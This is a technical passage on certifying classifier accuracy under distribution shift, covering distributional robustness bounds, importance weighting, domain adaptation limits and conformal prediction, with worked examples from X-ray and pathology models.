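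The test results are consistent with such errors. The sampling term allows for a 5 percent chance of failure, but under several attacks the limit failed in almost 10 percent of bins. The attacks were standard, and a stronger one might have made the limit fail more often.

Even where the limit held, it was usually loose. For the smaller transformers, it differed from the actual gap by 0.3 to 0.5 on average. If a model reports 90 percent confidence and the certified gap is 0.45, the model may be right only 45 percent of the time. Fillioux and colleagues call the work exploratory, and hospitals should not yet base decisions on its numbers.

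### Random corruptions instead of the worst case

Many conditions that degrade images, such as sensor noise and vibration, involve no attacker. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a model is right when a random corruption from a stated distribution alters the image. Certifying it limits the error rate but does not rule out errors. If an engineer applies 1,000 random blurs to an X-ray and the model labels every version correctly, the chance of an error on that X-ray under another blur drawn the same way is below 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

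Random changes to an image are much less harmful than changes of the same size chosen by an attacker. Suppose a Cityscapes image lies 0.1 away from a flat border between two answers. An attacker can cross the border with a change just over 0.1 in size. Sensor noise of one brightness level per value has a size of about 7, but it is spread over 3.1 million directions, only one of which leads straight to the border. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.004 in that direction, so the border is 25 standard deviations away and the noise will almost never reach it. Real borders are curved, but the example shows how a model with a tiny certified radius can be very reliable in ordinary noise.

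The method works for almost any corruption that a computer can simulate, including motion blur, for which worst-case certificates are hard to obtain. It can also reveal that a model performs poorly. For example, Zhang and colleagues used this type of measure to estimate that a tissue classifier would be right only 40 percent of the time under random motion blur.

The result depends on the distribution the engineer chose. If the blur in a fleet of cars is stronger than the simulated blur, the true error rate can exceed the bound. Errors may also cluster. A loose camera mount blurs every frame in a similar way, so a model that fails on 1 percent of random blurs could fail on nearly every frame from that car.

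## Can average accuracy be guaranteed for every population close to the tested one?

A bound on random corruptions holds only for the distribution of corruptions the engineer specified. A distributionally robust bound requires less knowledge, because the engineer states only how far the new population may be from the tested one. The bound covers every population within that distance.

Let P be the tested population, Q any other population, and D a measure of the distance between them. The worst-case risk of a model at radius ρ is its highest error rate on any Q with D(P,Q) ≤ ρ. Nobody can test the model on every such population, so researchers prove an upper limit on the worst-case risk using results from P alone.

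The choice of D determines which changes count as small. Wasserstein distance depends on how far the images have to move to turn one population into the other, while Hellinger distance depends on how much the two populations overlap. Suppose a new scanner leaves a faint mark in the corner of every X-ray. The mark moves each image only slightly, so the Wasserstein distance is small. But no image in the test had the mark, so the populations do not overlap and the Hellinger distance is 1, its maximum.

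### Limiting the average change per image

Kumar and colleagues certify a randomized version of a model. This version makes one noisy copy of each image and returns the original model's answer for that copy. It needs only one run per image because it doesn't take a vote over many noisy copies, as the smoothed classifiers that certify single inputs do. However, the same X-ray can get different answers on different runs.

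Suppose this randomized model has accuracy A on the tested population. Its accuracy on every population within Wasserstein distance ε is then at least A − ψ(ε), where, for normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ,

ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2σ)) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

Here erf is the error function.

If the distance between the tested population and the new one is at most ε, their images can be paired so that the two images in each pair have the same correct answer and are at most ε apart on average. As in the proof for single images, the clouds of noisy copies around two images a distance d apart overlap. The model's chance of being right can differ between the two images by at most ψ(d), the share of each cloud that lies outside the overlap. Average accuracy therefore falls by at most the mean of ψ(d) over all pairs. Because ψ rises ever more slowly as d grows, this mean is at most ψ of the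 mean distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

With σ = 0.8 and ε = 0.4, the loss of accuracy is at most 2Φ(0.25) − 1, or 19.7 percentage points. A randomized model with 85 percent accuracy in testing would have at least 65 percent accuracy on any population in the ball. If half of the images changed by 0.8 and the rest stayed the same, the loss would be at most 19.1 points.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They measured distance by the parameters of a transformation, not by pixel values. For colour shifts, each parameter is a power of 2, so a value of 1 doubles the intensity of one colour channel relative to the others. An average shift of 0.4 could mean that the reds are 32 percent stronger in every photograph, or that they are doubled in 40 percent of the photographs. Computing a certificate for the whole population from 100,000 samples, with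 99.9 percent confidence, took about 25 seconds on one graphics card.

The certified accuracy does not fall as ε grows for two kinds of change, hue shifts and colour shifts. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, and the randomized model rotates it by a random angle before classifying the image. A photograph whose hue has already shifted therefore produces the same distribution of noisy copies as the original, so ψ is 0. The certified accuracy was 87.9 percent for hue shifts of any size. It was 87.1 percent for colour shifts of any size, with a model that receives only one randomly chosen channel, rescaled to full intensity.

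These floors are high because colour matters little for telling a ship from a horse. If the hues in its input images were randomised, a camera model could not use colour to distinguish a red traffic light from a green one, and a pathology model would lose the information in the stain's colour.

For brightness and saturation, Kumar and colleagues drew the noise uniformly from a range of width a, which gives ψ(ε) = ε/a until the loss reaches 100 points. With a = 12, one of their settings, accuracy falls by at most 8.3 points per unit of average shift, where one unit doubles the average brightness before rescaling. A wider range lowers this limit, but it also distorts the images more and can reduce accuracy at zero shift. On randomly shifted images, the certified minimum accuracy was often higher than the accuracy an ordinary network achieved.

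The theorem works for a new camera or different lighting, where the scenes stay the same and only their appearance changes. It rarely works for a new mix of patients, because any change in prevalence makes the distance infinite. If a hospital starts X-raying more elderly people, the share with pneumonia will probably rise, so the certificate does not cover the change even if P(Y|X) stays the same.

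### Attackers with an average budget

The Wasserstein distance between the original population and an attacked one is at most the average size of the attacker's alterations, so the same theorem also bounds the loss of accuracy under attack. With pixel noise of σ = 0.25, an attacker whose changes average 0.1 in ℓ2 norm can lower accuracy by at most 15.9 percentage points.

With an average budget of 0.1, an attacker can leave four of every five films unchanged and change the fifth by 0.5. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius of 0.1 would not apply to the changed films. Kumar and colleagues simulated such an attacker, who skipped images that were already misclassified or would need a large change. Under this attack, an ordinary network's accuracy fell well below the minimum accuracy certified for the randomized model.

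In principle, one certificate can therefore cover natural and deliberate changes together. If a change in lighting moves the images by ε₁ on average and an attacker then moves them by another ε₂, the total is at most ε₁ + ε₂, and accuracy falls by at most ψ(ε₁ + ε₂).

However, the lighting change and the attacker's change must be measured in the same units, which limits how well they can be combined in practice. Brightening a 224 × 224 colour image by a tenth of the range from black to white has an ℓ2 size of about 39. With pixel noise of 0.25, the bound then allows accuracy to fall to zero. Measuring distance in units of brightness makes the lighting change small, but it puts the attacker's altered pixels at an infinite distance because no change in brightness could produce them.

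### Limiting the loss of overlap

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound the error of an unmodified model using nothing but its test results. They need no added noise, no Lipschitz constant and no access to the network's weights. Let p and q be the probability densities of image-and-answer pairs in the two populations. The Hellinger distance H is defined by

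H² = 1 − ∫√(pq),

so it is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. If the model's error rate on the tested population is e, its error rate on any population within Hellinger distance ρ is at most

e + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²)·√(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e).

The formula holds as long as ρ² ≤ 1 − √e, the point at which the limit reaches 100 percent.

It has a simple geometric meaning. The functions √p and √q behave like arrows of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1 − H². An error rate is also an angle: √p makes an angle of arcsin(√e) with the nearest arrow that puts no weight on misclassified images. Going from √p to √q can increase that angle by at most the angle between the two arrows. The new error rate is therefore at most

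sin²(arcsin√e + arccos(1 − ρ²)),

which multiplies out to the formula above.

If a model's error rate on the tested population is 5 percent, the corresponding angle is 12.9 degrees, whose squared sine is 0.05. A distance of 0.1 between the tested population and a new one adds 8.1 degrees. The squared sine of the total, 21.0 degrees, is 0.129, so the error rate on the new population is at most 12.9 percent. A distance of 0.3 adds 24.5 degrees instead and raises the limit to 36.9 percent.

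These limits are the tightest possible given only e and ρ, because some population in the ball reaches them. At a distance of 0.1, this worst-case population contains the same images as the test, but the ones the model gets wrong are 2.6 times as common.

Because p and q describe images together with their answers, the ball includes covariate, prevalence and concept shift. An engineer who knows which of these will occur can often calculate a tighter limit. If pneumonia doubles from 10 to 20 percent of patients, the Hellinger distance is 0.10 and the general limit on the error rate is 12.9 percent. But if only prevalence changes, the error rate cannot exceed 10 percent, and the model's sensitivity and specificity determine the exact rate.

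| Change in the population | Distance of Kumar and colleagues, in pixel units | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|
| A mark never seen in testing changes one pixel of every film by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Pneumonia rises from 10 to 20 percent of patients | Infinite | 0.10 |
| Films unlike any in the test replace 2 percent of the films at random | Depends on the new films | 0.10 |
| Radiologists change the label of 1 percent of films, each of which had only one possible label | Infinite | 0.10 |

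Weber and colleagues computed certificates that hold with 99 percent confidence for large image classifiers and for language models that sort restaurant reviews and pairs of sentences. They also generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for a photograph dataset and a review dataset, and all the measured errors stayed within the certified limits.

In another test, on handwritten digits, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red during training, and the classifier learned to rely on the colour. Weber and colleagues then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If 10 percent are swapped, the distance is 0.23. If a classifier made no errors before and gets every swapped digit wrong, its error rate rises to 10 percent, which is exactly the limit in the formula.

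The main weakness of Hellinger distance is that small differences accumulate quickly across many features. Shifting one normally distributed feature by 0.28 standard deviations gives a distance of 0.1, which corresponds to an overlap ∫√(pq) of 0.99. If 100 independent features all shift by that amount, the overlaps multiply to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, and the distance is about 0.80. For the model with a 5 percent error rate, the upper bound on error is then 98 percent. The pixels of an image are not independent, but there are far more than 100 of them, so a slight change in every film can make the bound useless.

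### Who supplies the radius?

Both theorems assume that the new population is within a given distance of the tested one, and an engineer seldom knows whether it is. This matters because a model's accuracy can differ widely between hospitals. Camelyon17 is a collection of small tissue images from five hospitals, with each image labelled by whether its centre contains tumour. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on images from three of the hospitals was 96.6 percent accurate on new images from those three, but 78.7 and 67.3 percent accurate on images from the other two.

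If its developers had chosen a Hellinger radius of 0.1, they would have guaranteed an accuracy of at least 89.7 percent, and accuracy at both new hospitals would have been lower. The theorem would still be true, because both hospitals' populations are more than 0.1 from the tested one. The formula implies that their distances are at least 0.21 and 0.30, ignoring sampling error. These are only minimums, and the true distances may well be close to 1, so even a radius of 0.30 might not have covered both hospitals.

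One remedy is to estimate the distance from images collected at the new hospital, which requires no labels if only the mix of images has changed. But Weber and colleagues call estimating Hellinger distance from data largely an open problem. A finite set of images cannot be used in place of the population, because its Hellinger distance from any continuous distribution is 1.

A hospital could train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, but this gives only a lower limit on the Hellinger distance between the two populations, and a certificate needs an upper limit. If the classifier is right 99 percent of the time on equal numbers of both, the distance must be at least 0.89, which is too large for a useful bound. If it does no better than guessing, the populations may be close, or the classifier may have missed the difference.

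Wasserstein distance remains informative when the populations do not overlap, as *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) points out, but estimating it for images takes an enormous amount of data. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, notes that the radius needed to cover the sampling error of N examples with n input values each shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n). For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, 10,000 times as many examples would reduce the radius by only 0.3 percent. Real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so the radius probably shrinks faster than this, but nobody knows how much faster for a given hospital's films.

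Past differences between sites can also help in choosing the radius. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) does this with voting records from several cities. It repeatedly splits the cities at random into groups of 80 and 20 percent, estimates the divergence between the groups, and chooses a radius from the results. It estimates changes in the voters' characteristics separately from changes in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. A company with scanners in 20 hospitals could do something similar, although the next hospital might differ more than any of the first 20. Even the voting records needed birth years merged into broader groups to keep the divergence finite, and images would need much coarser summaries.

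Recent methods choose the radius more systematically. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets it from the estimated likelihood that each feature will shift, which is feasible for a table of ages and blood tests but hard for pixels. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses a model to predict the radius from the data and proves that the guarantee holds at least as often as the predicted radius covers the true distance, but someone still has to establish how often it does.

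Instead of choosing a radius, an engineer can report the largest one within which the model is guaranteed to meet a required accuracy. For example, if a model has an error rate of 5 percent in testing, its accuracy stays above 90 percent for every population within a Hellinger distance of 0.068. A rise in the share of pneumonia patients from 10 to 16.5 percent would be enough to reach that distance. The radius helps engineers compare models and helps a hospital judge the margin against changes it understands, but it does not predict the model's accuracy at the next hospital.

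### Changes that the ball leaves out or should not include

Even a ball with a large radius can exclude some kinds of shift. The colour certificate of Kumar and colleagues, for example, no longer holds if a few images are slightly blurred. Their distances are fixed formulas, and no simple formula describes snow, so they leave weather to future work.

Some researchers train a generative model on examples of a real change and then certify against everything the model can generate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that such a certificate is only as good as the model's representation of the change. The verification contest's benchmark of slanted handwritten digits comes from this line of work. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists it as "Real-world distribution shifts".

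A covariate-only ball may omit more for some types of data than for others. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that people label images fairly consistently from place to place, whereas in tabular data missing variables often change the relation between inputs and answers. If so, holding the answers fixed is safer for a pedestrian detector than for a sepsis model that uses hospital records.

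Balls also include populations that no hospital will ever meet, and these can determine the bound. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives the example of a model that uses laboratory tests, which doctors may start to order differently. Without further limits, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The paper therefore specifies how ordering habits may change and searches only within those limits. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) also builds its set of populations from changes expected in the task, but lacks the general guarantee that comes with a ball.

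*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares training for the worst case in a ball with a related method that sets a performance target instead of a fixed radius. According to its error bounds, training over the ball is better when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, while the other method can do better when the direction is known but the size is very uncertain. A hospital about to buy a specific scanner is closer to the second situation.

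### Newer bounds, and the evidence from real sites

Chu's bound does not require a Lipschitz constant. It is computed by finding the largest increase in loss that a change of size t could cause on any test example, then taking the lowest concave curve that stays above this increase for every t. The bound is the curve's value at the chosen radius. For a loss that levels off, the curve can be much lower than the straight line that a Lipschitz constant gives. The bound works less well for a plain count of errors, because the curve then depends on the most fragile correctly classified example. If a change of 0.01 can cause that example to be misclassified, the bound at a radius of 0.005 allows the error rate to rise by 50 percentage points.

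Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, aim to connect these bounds to verification tools. They state that under covariate shift the average loss rises by at most the Wasserstein radius multiplied by a Lipschitz bound, which a tool can compute from the network's weights. This is false as stated. A model that always answers "no pneumonia" has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the formula implies that its error rate can never rise. Yet its error rate rises from 10 to 50 percent if the share of films showing pneumonia does. The proof compares the model's outputs on two images but assumes that each answer is as likely to be correct for one image as for the other. The inequality holds if each image's correct answer stays the same as the image changes, as in the theorem of Kumar and colleagues.

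For recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sensor readings, *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a bound that was much tighter than the Hellinger bound in tests with three artificial types of shift.

Published tests of any such certificate on a real change of hospital or road conditions are hard to find. The closest is an experiment in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), which estimated how accurate a clinical model would be on the worst-affected part of Hospital A's patients if doctors there changed how often they ordered a laboratory test. The actual accuracy at Hospital B, where doctors ordered the test at a very different rate, was lower than at Hospital A and close to the estimate. The method did not need a ball of nearby populations because the researchers knew which habit differed between the hospitals.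 But it produced only a statistical estimate for that one change, so a hospital that also had a new scanner could not have relied on it.

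## What can be guaranteed with data from the new road or hospital?

A guarantee over a worst-case ball has to hold for every population within the ball's radius because it uses no data from the new one. But a hospital about to adopt a model usually has plenty of its own X-rays, and a carmaker can record footage of a new city in a few days. Labels are scarcer because a radiologist or annotator has to supply each one. Unlabelled images are enough for some guarantees if the relation between image and label has not changed.

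### Reweighting the old test results

Suppose developers tested an X-ray classifier on 800 young and 200 old patients. It was wrong for 40 of the young patients (5 percent) and 40 of the old ones (20 percent), so its overall error rate was 8 percent. At the new hospital, 70 percent of patients are old. If the error rate within each age group stays the same, the overall rate there will be 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20, or 15.5 percent. The only data the new hospital needs to add to the developers' results is its patients' ages.

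Importance weighting generalises this calculation. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of images in the tested and new populations, and let ℓ(x,y) be 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. Under covariate shift P(y|x) is the same in both populations, so the error rate in the new one is

∫ ℓ(x,y) P(y|x) q(x) dx dy = ∫ [q(x)/p(x)] ℓ(x,y) P(y|x) p(x) dx dy.

The right-hand side is an average over the tested population, with each case weighted by the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). In the example, this ratio is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for young patients and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for old ones, so the 80 errors count as 40 × 0.375 + 40 × 3.5 = 155 out of 1,000, which is again 15.5 percent.

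Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted patients dominate it. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Here it is 1,000²/2,562.5, or about 390, so the 1,000 test results from the original hospital give about as much precision as 390 from the new one. If only 20 of the 1,000 test patients had been old, the effective sample size would be 41.

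The method only works if the test data overlap with the new data. If the test included nobody over 80, no weight can make up for the missing patients. The method also needs a known or well-estimated density ratio. Ages are easy to count, but for whole images engineers usually train a second classifier to tell new images from old ones. If it trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image a probability g of being new, the density ratio is g/(1 − g). That is 99 when g is 0.99 and 49 when g is 0.98, so an error of 0.01 in g can halve the weight. A new scanner that leaves a recognisable trace on every image pushes g towards 1 and makes the weights useless. Engineers can avoid this by weighting on a few recorded features, such as age and sex, but they then have to assume that the error rate within each group is the same at both hospitals.

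The last requirement is that there is no concept shift. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models Under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict whether colorectal cancer will return after surgery for its spread to the liver, using patients from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. The more two hospitals differed in their patients and outcomes, the less accurately a model trained at one predicted risks at the other, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. A good result at one outside hospital may therefore mean only that its patients were similar to those the model was trained on. Weighting the training data towards the averages in a published meta-analysis improved the predicted risks in most settings. But weights based on the records alone cannot correct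 for unrecorded differences in standards of care or genetic factors.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Suppose two hospitals take exactly the same kinds of X-ray, and one film in ten has a faint shadow. Radiologists at Hospital A label the shadow as disease, and those at Hospital B label it as normal.

A model that is perfect at hospital A is wrong on 10 percent of films at hospital B. Every density ratio is still 1, so no calculation on the images alone can distinguish B from a hospital that labels films as A does.

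The theory of domain adaptation, the study of models trained in one population and used in another, expresses this limit as a term in an error bound:

error at the new site ≤ error at the old site + discrepancy + λ.

Both added terms refer to a class of candidate classifiers, such as all networks of a certain design. The discrepancy is the largest increase, across all candidates, in how often the model disagrees with a candidate on new images compared with old ones, and it can be estimated without labels. λ is the lowest sum of old-site and new-site error that any single candidate achieves. In the shadow example λ is at least 10 percent, because a classifier has to treat the shadow one way or the other and is wrong at one of the hospitals.

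The proof compares the model with the candidate that achieves λ. At the old site, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement at the new site is at most their rate at the old site plus the discrepancy. Where they agree at the new site, the model is wrong only if the candidate is. Combining these facts gives the bound.

In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) points out that λ cannot generally be estimated without labels from the new site. Shai Ben-David and colleagues had shown in 2010 that a useful guarantee needs some control over how the old and new labels are related. Stavropoulos proves that a different training objective removes the old site's error from the bound, leaving λ plus the discrepancy and a small allowance for imperfect training. λ, which depends on concept shift, is then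 the only term that cannot be measured.

### Learning methods that can refuse

The discrepancy can also be very slow to compute, because for many simple classes of model the known algorithms take time that grows exponentially with the number of input features. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) proposed a learner that avoids this problem. It receives labelled data from the old site and unlabelled data from the new one, and either returns a classifier or stops without one. With high probability, any classifier it returns has an error of at most ε at the new site, and it does return one if the two populations are identical.

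One of their methods can be illustrated with two blood tests and a straight line that separates sick patients from healthy ones. Many lines fit the training data, but they all lie close together and disagree only about patients in the narrow region between them. The learner counts how many of the new patients fall in that region. If 1 percent do, every line that fits is wrong for at most 1 percent of the new patients, but if 30 percent do, the learner does not return a classifier.

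This reasoning assumes that a single line is correct for every patient at both hospitals, which excludes concept shift. Without that assumption the guaranteed error is ε plus a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

For more complicated models, the learner compares the averages of features and of products of features at the two sites. Suppose the correct classifier always lies between two polynomials that are close on the old data. If the averages match, the two polynomials are also close on the new data, so a polynomial fitted to the old data also works on the new data.

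*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) later extended the approach to small neural networks. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that refuse individual cases instead of whole populations. In the table, d is the number of features.

| Model | Condition on the training data | What the learner may refuse | Running time |
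|---|---|---|---|
| One flat border | Normally distributed | The whole population | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Decision tree of size s | Random yes/no features | The whole population | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded, with well-behaved averages | The whole population | Polynomial |
| "Or" of s "and" rules | Random yes/no features | Single cases | d^O(log² s) for a fixed error rate |

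X-rays and street scenes meet none of these conditions, and the models are far simpler than a modern image network. The conditions are also hard to drop. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without any assumption about the training data, refusing a whole population is as hard as refusing single cases. Even a single flat border between classes then leads to a problem that researchers have failed to solve efficiently for decades. A learner that can request labels for inputs it chooses avoids this difficulty for flat borders. For now, these results show what is possible in principle more than what a hospital could run.

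### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction works with any model, including a large image network. It returns a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, called its coverage, rather than bounding how often a single answer is wrong.

Suppose a hospital wants 90 percent coverage and has 99 labelled patients who were not in the training data. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, so a high score means a poor prediction. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new patient, the prediction set includes every answer whose score would be at or below that threshold.

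The guarantee requires the 99 patients and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new patient's score for the correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being at or below the threshold. With n labelled patients and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. A poor model has the same coverage but produces larger sets. Frames from one drive resemble each other, so a carmaker cannot treat them as exchangeable with frames from other drives.

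Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift in 2019. They give each labelled patient's score the weight w(x). They also include the new patient's weight, but assign it an infinite score because the correct answer is unknown. The threshold is the score at which the weights, added up from the lowest score, reach 90 percent of their total.

With 80 young and 19 old labelled patients and the earlier age weights, the total weight for a new old patient is 80 × 0.375 + 19 × 3.5 + 3.5 = 100. The new patient carries 3.5 percent of it, which leaves the labelled patients with more than the required 90 percent, so the threshold is finite. But if only 2 percent of the original population was old, and the hospital had labels for 97 young patients and 2 old ones, an old patient's weight would be 35 and the new patient would carry 26 percent of the total. The labelled patients would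 carry only 74 percent, so the set would have to include every possible answer. It would still meet the coverage guarantee but would be no use to the doctor.

Another problem is that the weights are estimated and can be wrong. In the X-ray example, if an engineer believes that half of the new patients are old when the true share is 70 percent, the predicted error rate is 12.5 percent instead of 15.5 percent. Prediction sets built with the same weights can miss the correct answer more often than the guarantee allows.

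Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, measured how much less often a certificate can be issued when the method allows for such mistakes. Their certificate is for a model that may abstain. It limits the share of wrong answers and guarantees that the model answers at least a chosen share of new cases. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method issued a certificate in 583 when it had the true weights and in 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was false. Weighted conformal prediction, which is not guaranteed to have both properties, clearly lacked them in 40 settings. A simpler method that made no allowance for error failed in 662. Liu and colleagues also prove that if only an upper limit on the weights is known, no amount of data is enough for a certificate that works across all such shifts.

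### Two tests of conformal prediction under shift

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a test case, although with business records rather than medical ones. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms, on data from before February 2020, set the thresholds using data from the following months, and tested on data from after July 2020. The target coverage was 90 percent.

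Coverage fell from 90.8 to 13.7 percent for payment terms, from 83.6 to 12.4 percent for the sales group, and from 93.5 to 21.8 percent for shipping conditions. It stayed at 99.9 percent for the sales office, and the remaining four tasks ended between 73 and 87 percent. On the worst tasks, the sets became smaller as coverage fell, so the predictions would have looked more certain to a user.

Three standard shift detectors raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but the strength of the alarm had almost no relation to the loss of coverage. The model's reliance on a single input predicted the loss better. In two of the three worst tasks, that input was the sales document's identification number, and hardly any of these numbers occurred in both periods. New numbers do not fully explain the coverage drops, because they must have appeared before the pandemic too, yet Lee found drops at least six times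 smaller in a comparison using only earlier dates.

Adaptive conformal inference, which widens the prediction sets after each miss, restored 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage on the three worst tasks. It needs a steady supply of correct answers, and for the sales group its sets grew to include at least 74 percent of the 459 possible answers. Retraining every three months helped with two of the tasks but barely helped with the sales group.

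Coverage can also look fine while the most important patients lose protection. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts death from lung cancer within two years. The model was applied to 123 patients, 28 of whom died, from a group with a lower death rate than the one it was trained on. The system released patients without review if their prediction set contained only "survives" and sent everyone else to a doctor.

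Li and colleagues used 31 patients to correct the model's risk scores for the lower death rate, 31 to set the conformal threshold and 61 to test the result. They repeated this with 200 random splits.

| Rule | Patients a doctor reviews | Patients who died but whom the system had released |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original scores | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, corrected scores | 42.5% | 39.0% |
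| Separate thresholds for death and survival | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The correction appeared to save more than half of the doctors' work, and overall coverage fell slightly, from 91.7 to 91.0 percent. But the sets included "dies" for only 61 percent of the patients who died, compared with all of them before the correction. The guarantee permits this because it allows the sets to miss 10 percent of all patients. If 22.8 percent of patients die, the sets can miss up to 44 percent of those who die.

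Setting a separate threshold for each outcome guarantees coverage for the patients who die, but at 90 percent coverage a finite threshold requires at least nine deaths among the labelled patients. With eight deaths, k is nine but there are only eight scores, so the threshold is infinite, every set includes "dies", and the system cannot release anyone. Samples of 31 labelled patients contained about seven deaths on average. Samples of 61 nearly always contained enough for a finite threshold, but doctors still had to review 85 percent of cases.

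All the splits reuse the same 123 patients, so the exact percentages could be quite different elsewhere. The prevalence correction was also not the only cause of missed deaths, since a second model, based on scan features, released about 41 percent of the patients who died with or without the correction.

### Adding a few labels

A random sample of labelled cases from the new site removes the need to assume a particular type of shift. The hospital can measure the error rate directly. If the rate is too high, the hospital can let the model answer only when it is confident and send the other cases to a doctor.

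*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to certify such a model. Before looking at the new labels, the engineer fixes a list of confidence thresholds. Starting with the strictest, the engineer counts the answered cases and the errors among them, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. If the limit is acceptable, the engineer tries the next threshold, and stops at the first failure. The fixed order keeps the chance of a false certificate at the chosen level across all the tests.

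To certify an error rate of at most 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, 29 answered cases are enough if the model gets them all right, because a model with a 10 percent error rate would do so with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent. A model with a true error rate of 5 percent will make some mistakes, and it needs 179 answered cases for an 80 percent chance of passing. Separate guarantees for 50 patient groups require 450 cases per group at that error rate, and 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9 percent, just under the limit.

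A network with 86 percent accuracy on photographs of skin lesions could answer 52 percent of cases under a single 10 percent error limit, and 46 percent with a separate guarantee for each of seven predicted lesion types.

Priye and colleagues also changed the conditions after certification, using text requests to a virtual assistant. The target was for at least 90 percent of answered requests to be correct. When the share of requests outside the assistant's abilities rose to 30 percent, only 75.3 percent of answers were correct, so the old certificate no longer held. They also simulated a conditional shift, a form of concept shift, by turning some confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests.

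| Change | Repair | Answers that are correct | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the true shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% conditional shift | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% conditional shift | New labels | No certificate | 0% |

Reweighting corrected the prevalence shift only when the weights were exact, and even then the model answered fewer than half of the requests. It could not correct the conditional shift, because the requests were the same as before and so every density ratio was 1. New labels helped with the 5 percent shift but roughly halved the number of requests answered. At 10 percent, even the most confident answers were wrong about one time in ten, so no threshold kept the error rate safely below the limit.

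A hospital first has to notice that it needs new labels. In the same experiments, a monitor that checked a sample of the traffic detected a 2.5 percent conditional shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3 percent of the time. The sizes of these effects may differ for images. A hospital might accept a model that passes half of its X-rays to a radiologist, but a car that handed control back to the driver for half of the journey would be of little use and might not leave the driver enough time to react.

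### Patients whose outcome nobody knows

Hospitals often have labels only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. If they treat those patients as a random sample, their estimate of the model's error rate can be wrong even at the original hospital.

In the earlier example of 800 young and 200 old patients, suppose the correct answer comes from a blood test that doctors ordered for 10 percent of the young and half of the old. The model then makes 4 errors on the 80 young patients tested and 20 on the 100 old patients tested. The error rate among tested patients is 24/180, or 13.3 percent, although the true rate at the original hospital is 8 percent. Correcting only for the new hospital's age mix gives an estimate of 18.8 percent, but the true rate there is 15.5 percent.

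*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) shows how to correct for both problems at once. Each tested patient's weight is the density ratio divided by the probability that a patient with the same recorded features would be tested. In the example, the weights are 0.375/0.1 = 3.75 for the young and 3.5/0.5 = 7 for the old. The weighted errors total 4 × 3.75 + 20 × 7 = 155 out of 1,000, or the correct 15.5 percent. The full method also predicts the model's error for each type of patient, which makes the result less sensitive to mistakes in the weights.

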